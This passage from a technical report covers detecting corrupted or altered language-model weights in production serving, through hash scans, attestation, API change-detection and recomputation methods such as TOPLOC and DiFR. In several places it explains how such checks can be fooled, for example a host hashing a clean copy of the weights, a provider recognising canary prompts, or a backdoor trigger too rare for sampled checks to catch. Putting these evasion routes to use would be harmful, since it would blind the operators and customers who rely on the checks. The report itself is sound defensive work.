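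The compiler bug was harder to find. It made a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens give badly wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. An older workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround in August.

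Users had begun to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token did not always lead to a wrong final answer. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied on them too heavily. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to one cause.

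The drop in quality was probably also hard to detect because only some requests were misrouted, which diluted its effect on the average. Anthropic did not publish how much quality fell on those requests, but suppose it fell by 10 percentage points from a normal level of 80%. At first, the average for Sonnet 4 would have fallen by 0.08 points, which would take about 1.5 million graded answers to detect. In the worst hour, it would have fallen by 1.6 points, which would take about 3,900.

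Most weight checks would have passed throughout. The stored weights were correct, so their hashes would have matched. A test vector like LM-Fix's would also have missed the compiler bug, because the test compares the model's values just before the software chooses a token, and the bug affected that choice. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on production systems. One way to do this would be to run canary prompts on each group of servers.

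In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described a similar problem, in which three changes to its products had made answers worse.

- On 4 March, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to reduce delays. They reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, they introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. The model became forgetful and repetitive until they fixed the bug on 10 April.
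- On 16 April, they added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the model's programming. They removed it on 20 April.

These faults were even less related to the weights, since they didn't affect the software that ran the models. At first, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from staff, and the instruction to be brief passed several weeks of testing. Later, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% fall. As in 2025, users' reports led to the discovery, so even a company with extensive tests still needed those reports.

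### What an outside customer can detect

A customer who reaches a model only through an API can't hash its weights or choose a replica, but they can send the same prompts over time and test whether the answers have changed. They can also compare two endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, to see whether both seem to run the same model.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared text from two endpoints. Its test measures how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from different endpoints match less often than answers from the same endpoint, the models probably differ. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models, with a 5% false-alarm rate. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models differed from the weights Meta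 published. Each audit cost less than $1.

Token probabilities carry more information than the chosen tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the prompt "x" and requested one output token and the probabilities of the most likely candidates. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method averages each token's log probability over several requests and compares the averages from two periods. It then shuffles the requests between the periods many times to see how often chance alone produces such a large difference.

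The researchers tested this on 290 altered versions of five small models, which they made by training the models further, adding noise to the weights or setting some weights to zero. They scored each method by the chance that it would rate a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
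| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Test of Gao, Liang and Guestrin | 0.670 | $146 |

Tracking probabilities worked well even when only one weight in 1,024 had become zero. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 8 million weights, so the result doesn't show whether the method could detect one flipped bit. An operator could send the same prompt to each replica using very little compute. Unlike an exact test vector, the prompt can run alongside users' requests, because the statistical test allows for small differences in rounding.

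Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need them. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other even with randomness switched off. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that it gives the same token consistently.

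To check an endpoint, their method sends five such prompts three times each and compares the answers with 50 earlier ones. An unchanged model that chose equally between two tokens would give the same token three times in a row on a quarter of the prompts, but it would do so on all five in only about one in 1,000 checks. The method scored 0.9 on a wider set of altered models and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best alternative that used only text scored 0.88 and cost $67. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

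Both methods found signs of change in real services. Tracking probabilities on 189 endpoints for over four months produced 37 suspected changes. The researchers asked four providers about some of the earlier ones, and none confirmed them. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly. The method based on near ties found eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, and one matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model. These tests can't distinguish a deliberate update from corruption, and most lasting changes across a whole service are probably deliberate or due to software.

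Providers can also make such monitoring harder. A provider could recognise the test prompts and answer them from an unchanged model. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for some models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks more expensive there. OpenAI's own interface still allowed them.

Dilution is a bigger obstacle to finding a corrupt replica. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries a customer needs when only some requests reach a different model. If a share ε of requests does so, and each of those answers gives the difference away with probability q, the chance that m queries all miss it is about e^(−εqm). To keep this chance below δ, the customer needs

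m = ln(1/δ) / (εq).

If one replica in 200 is corrupt, ε is 0.005. Even if every answer from that replica looked wrong, a customer would need about 600 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. The formula doesn't account for false alarms. The false-positive rate in the study's tests was about 5%, so 600 queries would produce around 30 suspicious answers from healthy replicas and only three from the corrupt one.

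*API-TAIL* (2026) tested an easier case, in which 10% of requests went to another model. With 200 queries, it detected the switch between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and prompts, with false-alarm rates no higher than 6.9%. A single corrupt replica in 200 would receive about 0.5% of requests. Outside customers can therefore notice when a whole service changes, but the operator is better placed to find one bad replica because it can send the prompts directly to each replica.

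## Checking a machine that may not be trusted

An attacker who controls the host can change the weights and hide the change by altering the program that checks them, the hashes it uses or the report it sends. A hash scan on that host could therefore keep reporting a match for months after the weights were changed.

Keeping the trusted record on a separate machine, as the shared service does, solves only part of the problem, because the attacker can keep a clean copy of the weights in the host's main memory. The scanner then hashes the clean copy while the accelerators run the altered one. A 140 GB copy would fit in the main memory of most large GPU servers. The separate machine can send a new random number with each hash request to stop the host from replaying an old result, but the host can still calculate a new one from the clean copy.

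### Which checks survive which attacker

A hostile co-tenant can disturb the model's memory through Rowhammer but can't tamper with the monitor. An attacker inside the serving process (the program that loads the model and answers requests) can overwrite weights directly and falsify its reports. An attacker who controls the host can do the same to every program on the machine.

| Check | Hostile co-tenant | Compromised serving process | Compromised host |
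|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware error counters | Useful, but a patient attacker can avoid most warnings | Miss ordinary writes | Miss ordinary writes, and the host can falsify the readings |
| Hash scan on the replica | Reliable | Reliable only if a separate program reads the accelerator's memory | Unreliable |
| Test vector | Detects changes that alter the result | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Canary prompts from another machine | Detect a clear loss of quality | The same, unless the attacker recognises the prompts | The same, unless the attacker recognises the prompts |
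| Recomputation on another machine | Detects changes larger than the tolerance | The same, if another program records the answers | The same, if another machine records the answers |

An operator who doesn't trust the host has two main options. One is to use hardware that isolates the model and the monitor from the host. The other is to check the model's answers on a different machine.

### What attestation proves, and when

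Confidential computing protects a virtual machine's memory from the host's operating system and administrators. NVIDIA extended it to GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Before sending any data, an operator can request an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what software is running. NVIDIA's description of the H100 and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describe the main steps.

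1. The GPU starts in confidential mode and measures its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, by hashing it.
2. The driver in the protected virtual machine opens a secure session with the GPU.
3. The GPU signs its measurements and issues them as an attestation report.
4. The CPU signs a similar report on the software that started in the virtual machine.
5. A separate machine checks both reports before it trusts the system.

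*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traced the GPU's signature to an identity key burned into each chip during manufacture. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read that key, so the host can't forge a report.

The firmware measurement stays valid after startup. The GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset (Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, 2025). But the weights are ordinary data that the serving software loads later. If a weight changed an hour after loading, a new report would contain the same firmware measurements as before.

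In its release notes for confidential computing, NVIDIA (2025) recommends regular attestations. Attestation fails if, for example, someone has restarted a GPU in developer mode, but it can't detect a changed weight unless the measured software also checks the weights.

An operator can put a hash scanner inside the protected virtual machine, so that the CPU's report covers the scanner and the scanner checks the weights throughout service. The scanner signs each result, along with a random number from the separate machine, using a key that the host can't read. This would suit the shared service, whose adversary controls the host's software but not the accelerator's firmware.

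The arrangement fails if an attacker gets into the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues point out that this machine holds all the sensitive code and has full authority to configure the GPU, so a break-in undermines the GPU's protection too. They cite many flaws that researchers have found in AMD's and Intel's versions of the technology. An attacker could also exploit a bug in the serving software after startup without changing the launch measurement.

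Running the scanner as a separate program would limit the damage from such a bug, but this can be hard. Programs often share GPU memory through CUDA interprocess communication. NVIDIA doesn't support it in Protected PCIe mode, which lets one virtual machine use eight Hopper GPUs. In that mode, the scanner may have to run inside the process it checks.

### Whether the hardware protects weights in use

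Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs encrypt their high-bandwidth memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the H100's memory as unprotected and says that its successor, the B100, encrypts its memory, but it includes no tests of a B100 in confidential mode because no cloud provider offered one. *CloakLM* (2026) states that Hopper and Blackwell, the generations of the H100 and B100, control who may read this memory but do not encrypt it, so the weights are stored in plain form.

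NVIDIA's release notes fit the second account better. They specify encrypted traffic between the GPU and its memory for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, whose memory chips are outside the GPU package. They make no such claim for Hopper or the B200. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system protects GPU memory and register states, but "protects" could mean anything from access control to a full check for changes.

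Memory encryption keeps data secret but doesn't necessarily reveal changes to it. In one common form, a flipped bit in the encrypted data scrambles a whole 16-byte block when the hardware decrypts it. A fault that error correction missed would then damage eight bf16 weights instead of one. Detecting the change requires an integrity check, such as a keyed code stored with the data. The release notes don't mention one for GPU memory.

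Access control still blocks the easiest attack, in which the host overwrites weights on the accelerator. In the single-GPU mode, NVIDIA also assigns each GPU to one virtual machine, so another customer can't run Rowhammer on the same card. But access control doesn't prevent random faults or flaws in the virtual machine, and Gu and colleagues note that the design doesn't cover attackers who physically open the chip package to reach its memory.

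### Repeating the work on another machine

In recomputation, a separate machine with a clean copy of the weights repeats some of the replica's work and compares the results, so the check doesn't require trust in the replica.

The log must include the prompt, the answer, the model version and the settings used to choose tokens. A system outside the host, such as the gateway that passes answers to users, has to record it, because the host could log clean answers and send altered ones.

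Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the trusted machine already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens together, while the replica has to generate them one at a time. *DiFR* reports that checking is about three to five times faster. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on strangers' computers, reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation. That figure is a maximum, so an operator should plan for much less.

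Rounding can differ between machines and batch sizes, so the methods below allow a tolerance instead of requiring exact agreement.

### TOPLOC and the largest values in the last layer

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate values a model computes from its weights and the input. Storing them in full would take too much space. The last layer's activations from a 70-billion-parameter model would take up 6.7 TB for 100,000 answers of 4,096 tokens each.

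TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest activations from the last layer, once every 32 tokens. Large values are the least sensitive to rounding. The replica must also record their positions, so it fits a polynomial through the points.

In a simplified version with two points, suppose the largest values are 3 at position 1 and 9 at position 4. The line y = 2x + 1 passes through both points, so the replica sends only the coefficients 2 and 1. The trusted machine finds its own two largest values and puts their positions into the formula. Positions 1 and 4 give 3 and 9, which match its values. If it had found a large value at position 3 instead, the formula would give 7, which would probably not match that value. The real polynomial has 128 coefficients and uses whole-number arithmetic, and each record takes 258 bytes.

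The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 values have different exponents, or if the fraction bits of the rest differ too much on average. Ong and colleagues tested the same model on different GPUs and with different attention routines, and found at most 28 exponent mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model produced at least 125, so TOPLOC classified every case correctly.

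These tests involved much larger changes than one flipped bit. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a small amount of further training is significantly harder to detect. A corrupt weight that changes 20 exponents would pass the check, because honest machines can differ by more than that.

TOPLOC also can't detect errors in the output matrix, which turns the last layer's activations into a score for each possible token. In Llama 3.1 8B, this matrix holds about 6.5% of the weights. If one of these weights is wrong, the replica may choose a wrong token, but the trusted machine then processes the same token and gets matching activations.

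*DiFR* points out that a dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run that text through the correct model, and submit the resulting activations. This would save no money, so a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model is unlikely to do it, but the extra computing would matter little to a saboteur.

### DiFR and the choice of tokens

*DiFR* avoids this weakness by checking the tokens themselves. Most serving software chooses a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and picking the candidate with the highest total. A number called the seed determines all of the noise, so if the trusted machine uses the same seed, it should nearly always choose the same token as the replica. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched.

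When the tokens differ, the method, called Token-DiFR, measures how far the total for the replica's token falls below the highest total. The totals below use made-up scores for the next word in a sentence about water.

| Token | Score with trusted weights | Noise | Total | Gap if the replica chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lake | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0 |
| river | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| sofa | −2.0 | 0.1 | −1.9 | 7.4 |

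Rounding could explain a gap of 0.2, but almost certainly not one of 7.4. The method averages the gaps over many tokens, capping the largest so that one odd token can't dominate the average.

In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, after 300 tokens Token-DiFR could almost perfectly separate a correct model from one with weights compressed to 4 bits. Storing cached attention data in an 8-bit format is a smaller change, and detecting it typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The replica needs no extra computation, but the trusted machine must know the seed and the exact method of choosing tokens.

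The method can also catch software faults that leave the weights intact. In one test, the software ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the leading candidates. Token-DiFR detected this on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the basic average missed the mildest version of the fault when the reference combined results from different GPUs. Giving more weight to rare large gaps fixed this. Using the same type of GPU and software on both machines also made small changes easier to detect.

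A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations instead of tokens. It compresses them with a random projection, which reduces thousands of values to a few weighted sums while roughly preserving the distances between activation vectors. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. But like TOPLOC, it can't show that the model generated the tokens in the answer.

None of these experiments corrupted individual weights. Compressing a model's weights to 4 bits changes nearly all of them slightly, whereas a bit flip changes one weight, sometimes enormously. A flip that produces gibberish should be obvious within a few tokens, but the results don't show how many tokens it would take to detect a subtler one.

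### TensorCommitments and its criticism of TOPLOC

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check a replica without rerunning the whole model. The replica first sends a commitment, a short cryptographic tag that binds it to one set of activations for every layer. The checking machine then asks for a few values from layers it chooses. The replica has to prove that these values match the tag, and the checking machine recalculates them from the correct weights.

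For a LLaMA2 model with 13 billion parameters, this added 98.6 milliseconds to a ten-second answer, or 0.97%. Checking took 12 milliseconds and needed no GPU. A full cryptographic proof gives a stronger guarantee but is far slower. One such system took 803 seconds per proof in the same comparison, so a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days if every token needed its own proof.

Baser and colleagues claim that TOPLOC misses edits that preserve the final activations, including noise in early layers and small structured changes to the weights. They report that their method detected 96.02% of attacks, compared with 82.59% for TOPLOC.

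Their claim needs a qualification, because the final activations and the output matrix determine the probability of every token. An edit that preserved all the activations could therefore change the answer only by altering that matrix. But an edit can change the answer undetected if it preserves just the 128 values that TOPLOC records, or keeps their changes within the tolerance. In one of their attacks, the attacker copies those values from a clean run. The criticism is therefore strong for a capable attacker but weaker for accidental faults, whose effects nobody is concealing.

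Ong and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly, though they had already acknowledged in their paper that subtle changes are difficult to detect. Baser and colleagues found that TOPLOC, using its fixed thresholds, detected only 62% of cases with 4-bit weights. Results from *DiFR* suggest that those thresholds are much of the problem, because TOPLOC's recorded values revealed 4-bit weights within a few tokens when the thresholds were fitted to each model.

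The comparison also gives a detection rate of 0% for storing the last layer's activations in full, which is odd because TOPLOC computes its record from those same activations. The 82.59% figure therefore needs independent confirmation.

TensorCommitments has its own difficulty with isolated faults. It checks whether each layer's output follows from that layer's input, so an error shows up only in the layer where it began. Later layers correctly process the wrong value and pass. If the checker chooses the damaged layer with probability p, a share ρ of that layer's values are wrong by more than the tolerance, and the checker samples k of them, the chance of detection is

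p × [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ].

One wrong weight in a layer's final matrix might change only one of 4,096 output values for each token. A check of 100 values would then have about a 2.4% chance of finding the error, even if those values always came from the right layer. Recomputing the whole answer makes a large error easier to detect because the error has more chance to spread to other values.

| Method | Extra work for the replica | Work for the checker | Main gap |
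|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 0.26 ms and about 8 bytes per token | One pass through the model on a GPU | Small weight changes, the output matrix and invented text |
| Token-DiFR | None | One pass with the same seed | Small shifts, especially when the two machines differ |
| Activation-DiFR | Often less than one byte per token | One pass through the model on a GPU | The output matrix and invented text |
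| TensorCommitments | 0.97% of the time for an answer | 12 ms without a GPU | Errors in unsampled values or within the tolerance |

An operator with a spare trusted accelerator would probably do best with Token-DiFR. It adds no work to the replica, covers the output matrix and doesn't rely on activations supplied by the suspect machine.

### How many requests to recompute

Recomputing every answer would take a lot of compute, so the operator can check a random sample, chosen after the answers have left the replica. *DiFR* warns that a provider that knows which kind of request gets checked can use the correct model only for those requests. *INTELLECT-2* also uses unpredictable sampling and withholds payment for bad work, but penalties don't prevent hardware faults or deter saboteurs.

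Suppose the operator recomputes a share s of requests, and each recomputation of a corrupted replica's work exposes the problem with probability q. The average number of requests before the first detection is

1 / (s × q).

With s at 0.1% and q at 30%, this is 1 ÷ 0.0003, or about 3,300 requests. A replica that answers one request a second would reach that number in 56 minutes. The wait can be much longer than this average, and there is a 5% chance that the corruption will go undetected for 10,000 requests, or nearly three hours.

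These are requests to the corrupted replica alone. If 16 replicas share the traffic equally, the whole service will answer about 53,000 requests before the first detection.

The shared service's target is a 99% chance of detecting any change that lasts ten minutes. If the same 30% figure applied, it would have to recompute about 2.5% of requests, or one every two or three seconds across 16 replicas. That adds little load, but it amounts to about 13 million recomputations a year. Staying within the limit of one false alarm a year would therefore require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 13 million per check, whereas *DiFR* mostly reports detection at a rate of 1%. After a suspicious answer, the operator should therefore recompute many more from the same replica before alerting staff.

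The 30% figure also assumes that the corruption affects ordinary requests. Fogel and colleagues showed that a small change to a model's weights can have almost no effect until a particular trigger appears. If only a share r of requests contains the trigger, the average wait becomes

1 / (s × r × q).

Suppose one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, and recomputing such a request always exposes the change. If 0.1% of requests are recomputed, the first detection would take 100 million requests on average, or more than three years at one request a second. Even if every request were recomputed, it would take 100,000 requests on average, because recomputation can't expose the change until a request contains the trigger.

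A deliberate trigger could be even rarer, and the attacker might be the only person who uses it. If they used it 100 times, a 0.1% sample would have a 90% chance of missing all of those requests. A hash scan doesn't depend on the trigger, so even if the shared service also recomputed answers, it would still need a scanner that the host can't falsify.

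## Acting on an alarm and proving that the monitor works

After an alarm, the operator should take the replica out of service before looking for the cause. In training jobs at ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues found that the most useful step in an incident was to remove the suspicious machines quickly and find the defective GPU later. The job restarted within an hour and kept running while engineers took up to another hour to confirm which GPU was faulty. In a fleet of 100 replicas, removing one reduces capacity by only 1%.

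The monitor should identify the faulty replica when it raises an alarm. Otherwise, engineers can't safely use the inference cluster until they find the faulty machine, and tracing small errors can take extensive debugging (Meta, 2025).

### The order of work

1. Stop sending requests to the replica, and move its unfinished requests to another one.
2. Repeat the check that raised the alarm.
3. Save the altered memory.
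4. Compare it with a clean copy.
5. Restore the correct weights.
6. Test the replica again before it serves users.

In step 1, another replica should restart any unfinished answers, because a replica with wrong weights would use those weights to finish them. This differs from the usual advice for failing hardware, such as NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage*, which for several memory errors recommends letting running work finish before a reset. A replica that receives 20 requests a second and takes 20 seconds to answer each one has about 400 unfinished answers at any moment.

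A replica should not return to service just because a repeated check passes. The chip may have miscalculated the first hash, which would mean its arithmetic is faulty, or an attacker may have restored the correct weights before the second check.

The operator has to save the memory before any reload or reset, because both destroy the evidence. NVIDIA's *Error Recovery and Response Flags* tells operators to end every program on a GPU before they reset it, and the weights are lost when the program that loaded them ends. Saving a 140 GB model takes 28 seconds if the server can write 5 GB a second. The operator should also save the error counts, the software versions, the position of each block in memory and the input that triggered the alarm. When the hardware detects an uncorrectable error and confines it to one program, the driver ends that program immediately, according to NVIDIA's *Response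 to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*, so the operator can't save the memory and has only the logs.

The clean copy for step 4 should come from a healthy replica with the same type of accelerator and the same weight layout. The software compares the two copies bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Here is the result for a bf16 weight of 0.015625 whose top exponent bit has flipped:

| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction |
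|---|---|---|---|
| Clean copy | 0 | 01111001 | 0000000 |
| Saved copy | 0 | 11111001 | 0000000 |
| Difference | 0 | 10000000 | 0000000 |

*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025) proposes inferring where the damage is by disturbing parts of the corrupted model and measuring how its loss responds. This could help an operator who has no clean copy, but one with a trusted record can find the damage directly.

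In step 5, the operator should reload the weights from the verified file, or from another replica whose hashes match the record, and clear the cached attention data. The operator should also check any replica that copied its weights from the corrupt one. Step 6 should include a hash scan, a test vector and a batch of canary prompts.

### Reloading, repairing and withdrawing the chip

Reloading the weights is the better choice in almost every data centre because it replaces all of them, including damaged ones that the check missed. Repair in place, as in RADAR and LM-Fix, makes sense only when the device can't easily fetch a clean copy and the damage is a few isolated, accidental bit flips.

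Neither method fixes the hardware. NVIDIA's recommendations depend on the numbered codes in the GPU's error log.

| What the log shows | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Uncorrectable error confined to one program (94) | Restart the program, and reset the GPU when convenient |
| Uncorrectable error that the hardware could not confine (95) | Reboot the machine at once, unless several users share the GPU in separate partitions |
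| Double-bit error (48), followed by a record of retired or remapped memory (63 or 64) | Let running work finish, then reset the GPU |
| On an A100, a row remap that the GPU failed to record (64) | Reboot the machine at once |
| High rate of single-bit errors (92) | Run NVIDIA's field diagnostic |

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* tells operators to diagnose a fault by matching a whole rule, including codes that must be absent, rather than relying on a single code. On older GPUs, for instance, code 63 by itself comes from a single-bit error and doesn't need immediate action, but if code 48 also appears, the GPU needs a reset.

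The operator should withdraw a chip if a row remap fails, if bits change again in the same place after a reset, or if the chip gives a wrong result that healthy chips do not. One confirmed wrong result is enough because Zheng and colleagues found that the wear behind such errors is irreversible and that the error rate usually rises.

Passing a standard test should not clear a suspect chip. NVIDIA's long diagnostic is easy to fit in, at about 30 minutes, but in ByteDance's comparison, hardware diagnostic tools found only 30% of the defective GPUs, and GPU-Burn, a common stress test, found 20%. The four GPUs that gave wrong results when multiplying matrices were all correct in bf16 and FP16 but wrong in at least one other number format, so a matrix test run only in bf16 and FP16 would have passed them.

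It is better to replay the requests that raised the alarm, using the same software and number formats, and compare the results with those of a healthy chip. The replay should record as little as possible. When engineers recorded intermediate results in detail, two defective GPUs made errors less often, probably because the extra work changed the timing.

A chip may fail the operator's replay but pass the manufacturer's test. NVIDIA says its field diagnostic is usually necessary before a customer can return a GPU. If the chip passes, the saved requests and wrong results are the operator's best evidence for a return. The chip should stay out of service whether or not the manufacturer accepts it.

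### From the evidence to the cause

| Evidence | Likely cause | Test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated flips and rising error counts | Weak memory cells or Rowhammer | Look for flips in neighbouring rows, and find out who else used the card |
| Three or more flips within 16 bytes, and one extra corrected error | Error correction that changed the wrong bit | Reset the GPU, reload, and watch the same rows |
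| Isolated flips and no change in the error counts | A write by faulty software or an intruder, or a fault that error correction missed | Check which programs could write to that memory |
| A continuous stretch of memory that holds unrelated data | A stray write by other software | Compare the data with what other programs were using |
| Whole tensors (arrays of weights) that differ | A loading or conversion error | Load the same file on another machine |
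| Correct weights and wrong outputs on one machine | Faulty arithmetic | Run the same input and software on a healthy chip |
| Correct weights and wrong outputs on every machine | Faulty serving software, or a trusted record taken from wrong weights | Compare with a different serving program |

Error counts help with memory faults but not with faulty arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues found no connection between those counts and the wrong results from their defective GPUs, whose clock speeds and temperatures also looked normal.

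Operators often can't tell from the evidence whether a flip was an accident or an attack. Weak cells and Rowhammer both cause isolated flips and rising counts. The position of a single flip isn't conclusive either. An accidental flip in a bf16 weight hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, while an attacker might choose that bit every time, so finding a flip there raises the odds of an attack by at most a factor of 16. An operator who had assumed that one such incident in 10,000 was an attack would then raise the estimate to at most about one in 625.

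Several flips can provide more evidence of the cause than one. The chance that ten independent flips would all hit the top exponent bit is about one in a trillion. But the flips may not be independent, because a defective data line can damage the same bit position in many weights. Changes to weights that are far apart in memory but known to be damaging together would be better evidence of an attack, as would a record of an unauthorised login. An attacker can also choose flips that look random, so a random-looking pattern doesn't rule out an attack.

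If the cause remains unclear and other customers share the hardware, the operator should treat the incident as a possible attack by moving the replica to a card that nobody else uses, reinstalling the host's software from a trusted copy and replacing any passwords or keys stored on the host. These steps are inconvenient if the cause was an accident, but leaving an intruder on the host would be much worse.

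### Ekka, a tool for finding faults in serving software

If the weights are correct and a healthy chip gives the same wrong outputs, the serving software is the most likely cause. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved bugs in vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving program. In each case, the software kept running without an error message. The most common symptom, in 44% of cases, was normal-looking text that scored worse on tests. About half of the causes were in the model definition or in GPU routines, and 19% were rounding problems with no mistake in the logic.

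A bug in vLLM lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. When asked to add up a $29 food order, the model answered $100. Gu and colleagues explain in a blog post that five out of every six layers in Gemma 3 should use only recent tokens, but vLLM applied this limit to every layer. Developers took three months to find the mistake.

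The Ekka system compares the faulty program with a trusted one that runs the same model. It does this mostly with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

1. **Match the parts.** The two programs may divide the model differently. For example, vLLM calculates queries, keys and values in one operation, while the reference program uses three.
2. **Align the values.** The language model writes short pieces of code that put the intermediate values from both programs into the same shape and order.
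3. **Find the first lasting difference.** Ekka calculates an error ratio for each part and looks for the place where it rises and stays high.

The error ratio is

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε).

X_T is the suspect program's output, X_R is the trusted program's output at the same low precision, and Y_R is the trusted program's output at full precision. The double bars denote the size of a difference, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The ratio compares the suspect program's error with the error that rounding alone causes. If rounding moves the trusted output by 0.01, a suspect output that is off by 0.009 has a ratio of 0.9, and one that is off by 0.13 has a ratio of 13.

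Ekka treats a ratio above 1.5 as suspicious. In the paper's illustration, the ratios for successive parts are 0.83, 1.05, 1.02, 12.78 and 15.23. The fourth part, attention, is the likely source of the error, which then carried into the fifth. In tests of three models, at least 99% of healthy parts had ratios of 1.41 or less, while the parts at fault in nine bugs had ratios from 3.1 to 1,094.

On 17 real bugs, Ekka identified the faulty part on the first attempt 80% of the time, and at least once in five attempts for 88% of the bugs. Two general-purpose coding agents scored 28 and 34 percentage points lower on the first attempt. Each system could list three suspects per attempt, so engineers may still have to check several parts of the program. A diagnosis cost just under $30 on average. At the same prices, a case with the largest recorded input and output would cost about $49.

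How well Ekka works also depends on its language model. An appendix to the longer version of the paper, *Ekka* (2026), reports that on the same nine bugs, the first-attempt success rate was 84% with Sonnet and 67% with a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

The 80% figure applies to a favourable set of bugs. Gu and colleagues began with 36 candidates from their study and left out 24, often because the model was too large or needed hardware they lacked. They added five newer bugs to the remaining 12, making 17. Ekka also diagnosed four unresolved bugs, one of which is among the 17, and the developers confirmed all four.

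Three of the 17 bugs were loading errors. In one, a machine never loaded the matrix that turns the model's final values into token scores. Replicas that shared this bug would have matching hashes, so comparing the program with an independent one can catch errors that hash scanning misses.

Ekka works only if the difference appears every time, and its developers say it is less suitable for hardware corruption. A simpler way to check a suspect chip is to run the same software and input on it and on a healthy chip, with fixed settings, and compare the output of each layer bit by bit.

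### Which past answers are suspect

A passing hash scan shows that the weights were correct when the scan read them. If the next scan fails, the change happened at some point in between, so every answer from that period is suspect. With r requests a second and T seconds between scans, the number is

r × T = 20 × 600 = 12,000

for a replica that answers 20 requests a second and gets a scan every ten minutes. If the replica takes another ten seconds to stop, the total rises by 200. A change at a random moment would affect about 6,000 answers on average, but the scan can't show which ones. Meta (2022) describes the same kind of gap in its tests during maintenance, since a machine can corrupt data between one test and the next.

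Faulty arithmetic can leave far more suspect answers because a defective chip may pass many tests before it fails one. If a fault appears in one test out of 50, the operator would need to go back 228 tests to be 99% confident of covering the whole time the chip was faulty. With a test every five minutes, that is 19 hours, or about 1.4 million answers at 20 a second.

A clean replica can check the suspect answers if the service has kept the prompts, the answers and the settings used to choose tokens. At the checking speeds DiFR reports, a replica that generates 20 answers a second could check 12,000 answers in two to three and a half minutes. It should first check answers that triggered an action, such as running code or changing a customer's record.

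If privacy rules prevent the service from keeping prompts, the operator can still load the saved memory onto an isolated replica and compare its answers to typical questions with those of a clean replica. If none of 300 answers differs, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar answers were affected, or fewer than 120 out of 12,000. This estimate doesn't cover unusual requests, such as those that trigger a hidden change.

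### Testing the monitor by fault injection

An operator can test the monitor by corrupting a replica on purpose. The test replica should serve no users and share no cached data with live replicas, and no other replica should copy weights from it.

Existing research tools can do much of the fault injection needed to test a monitor. LLMFI, by Huang and colleagues, lets the user choose a fault's type, location and timing through a settings file. The tool in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* injects faults into the GPU's calculations instead. It can inject one or several faults per run, at random or in a chosen bit. The operator needs to test with faults in both weights and calculations, because changing weights doesn't test a check for faulty arithmetic.

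| What to vary | Cases to include | Weakness it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bit position | Every bit of each number format | A check that misses small changes |
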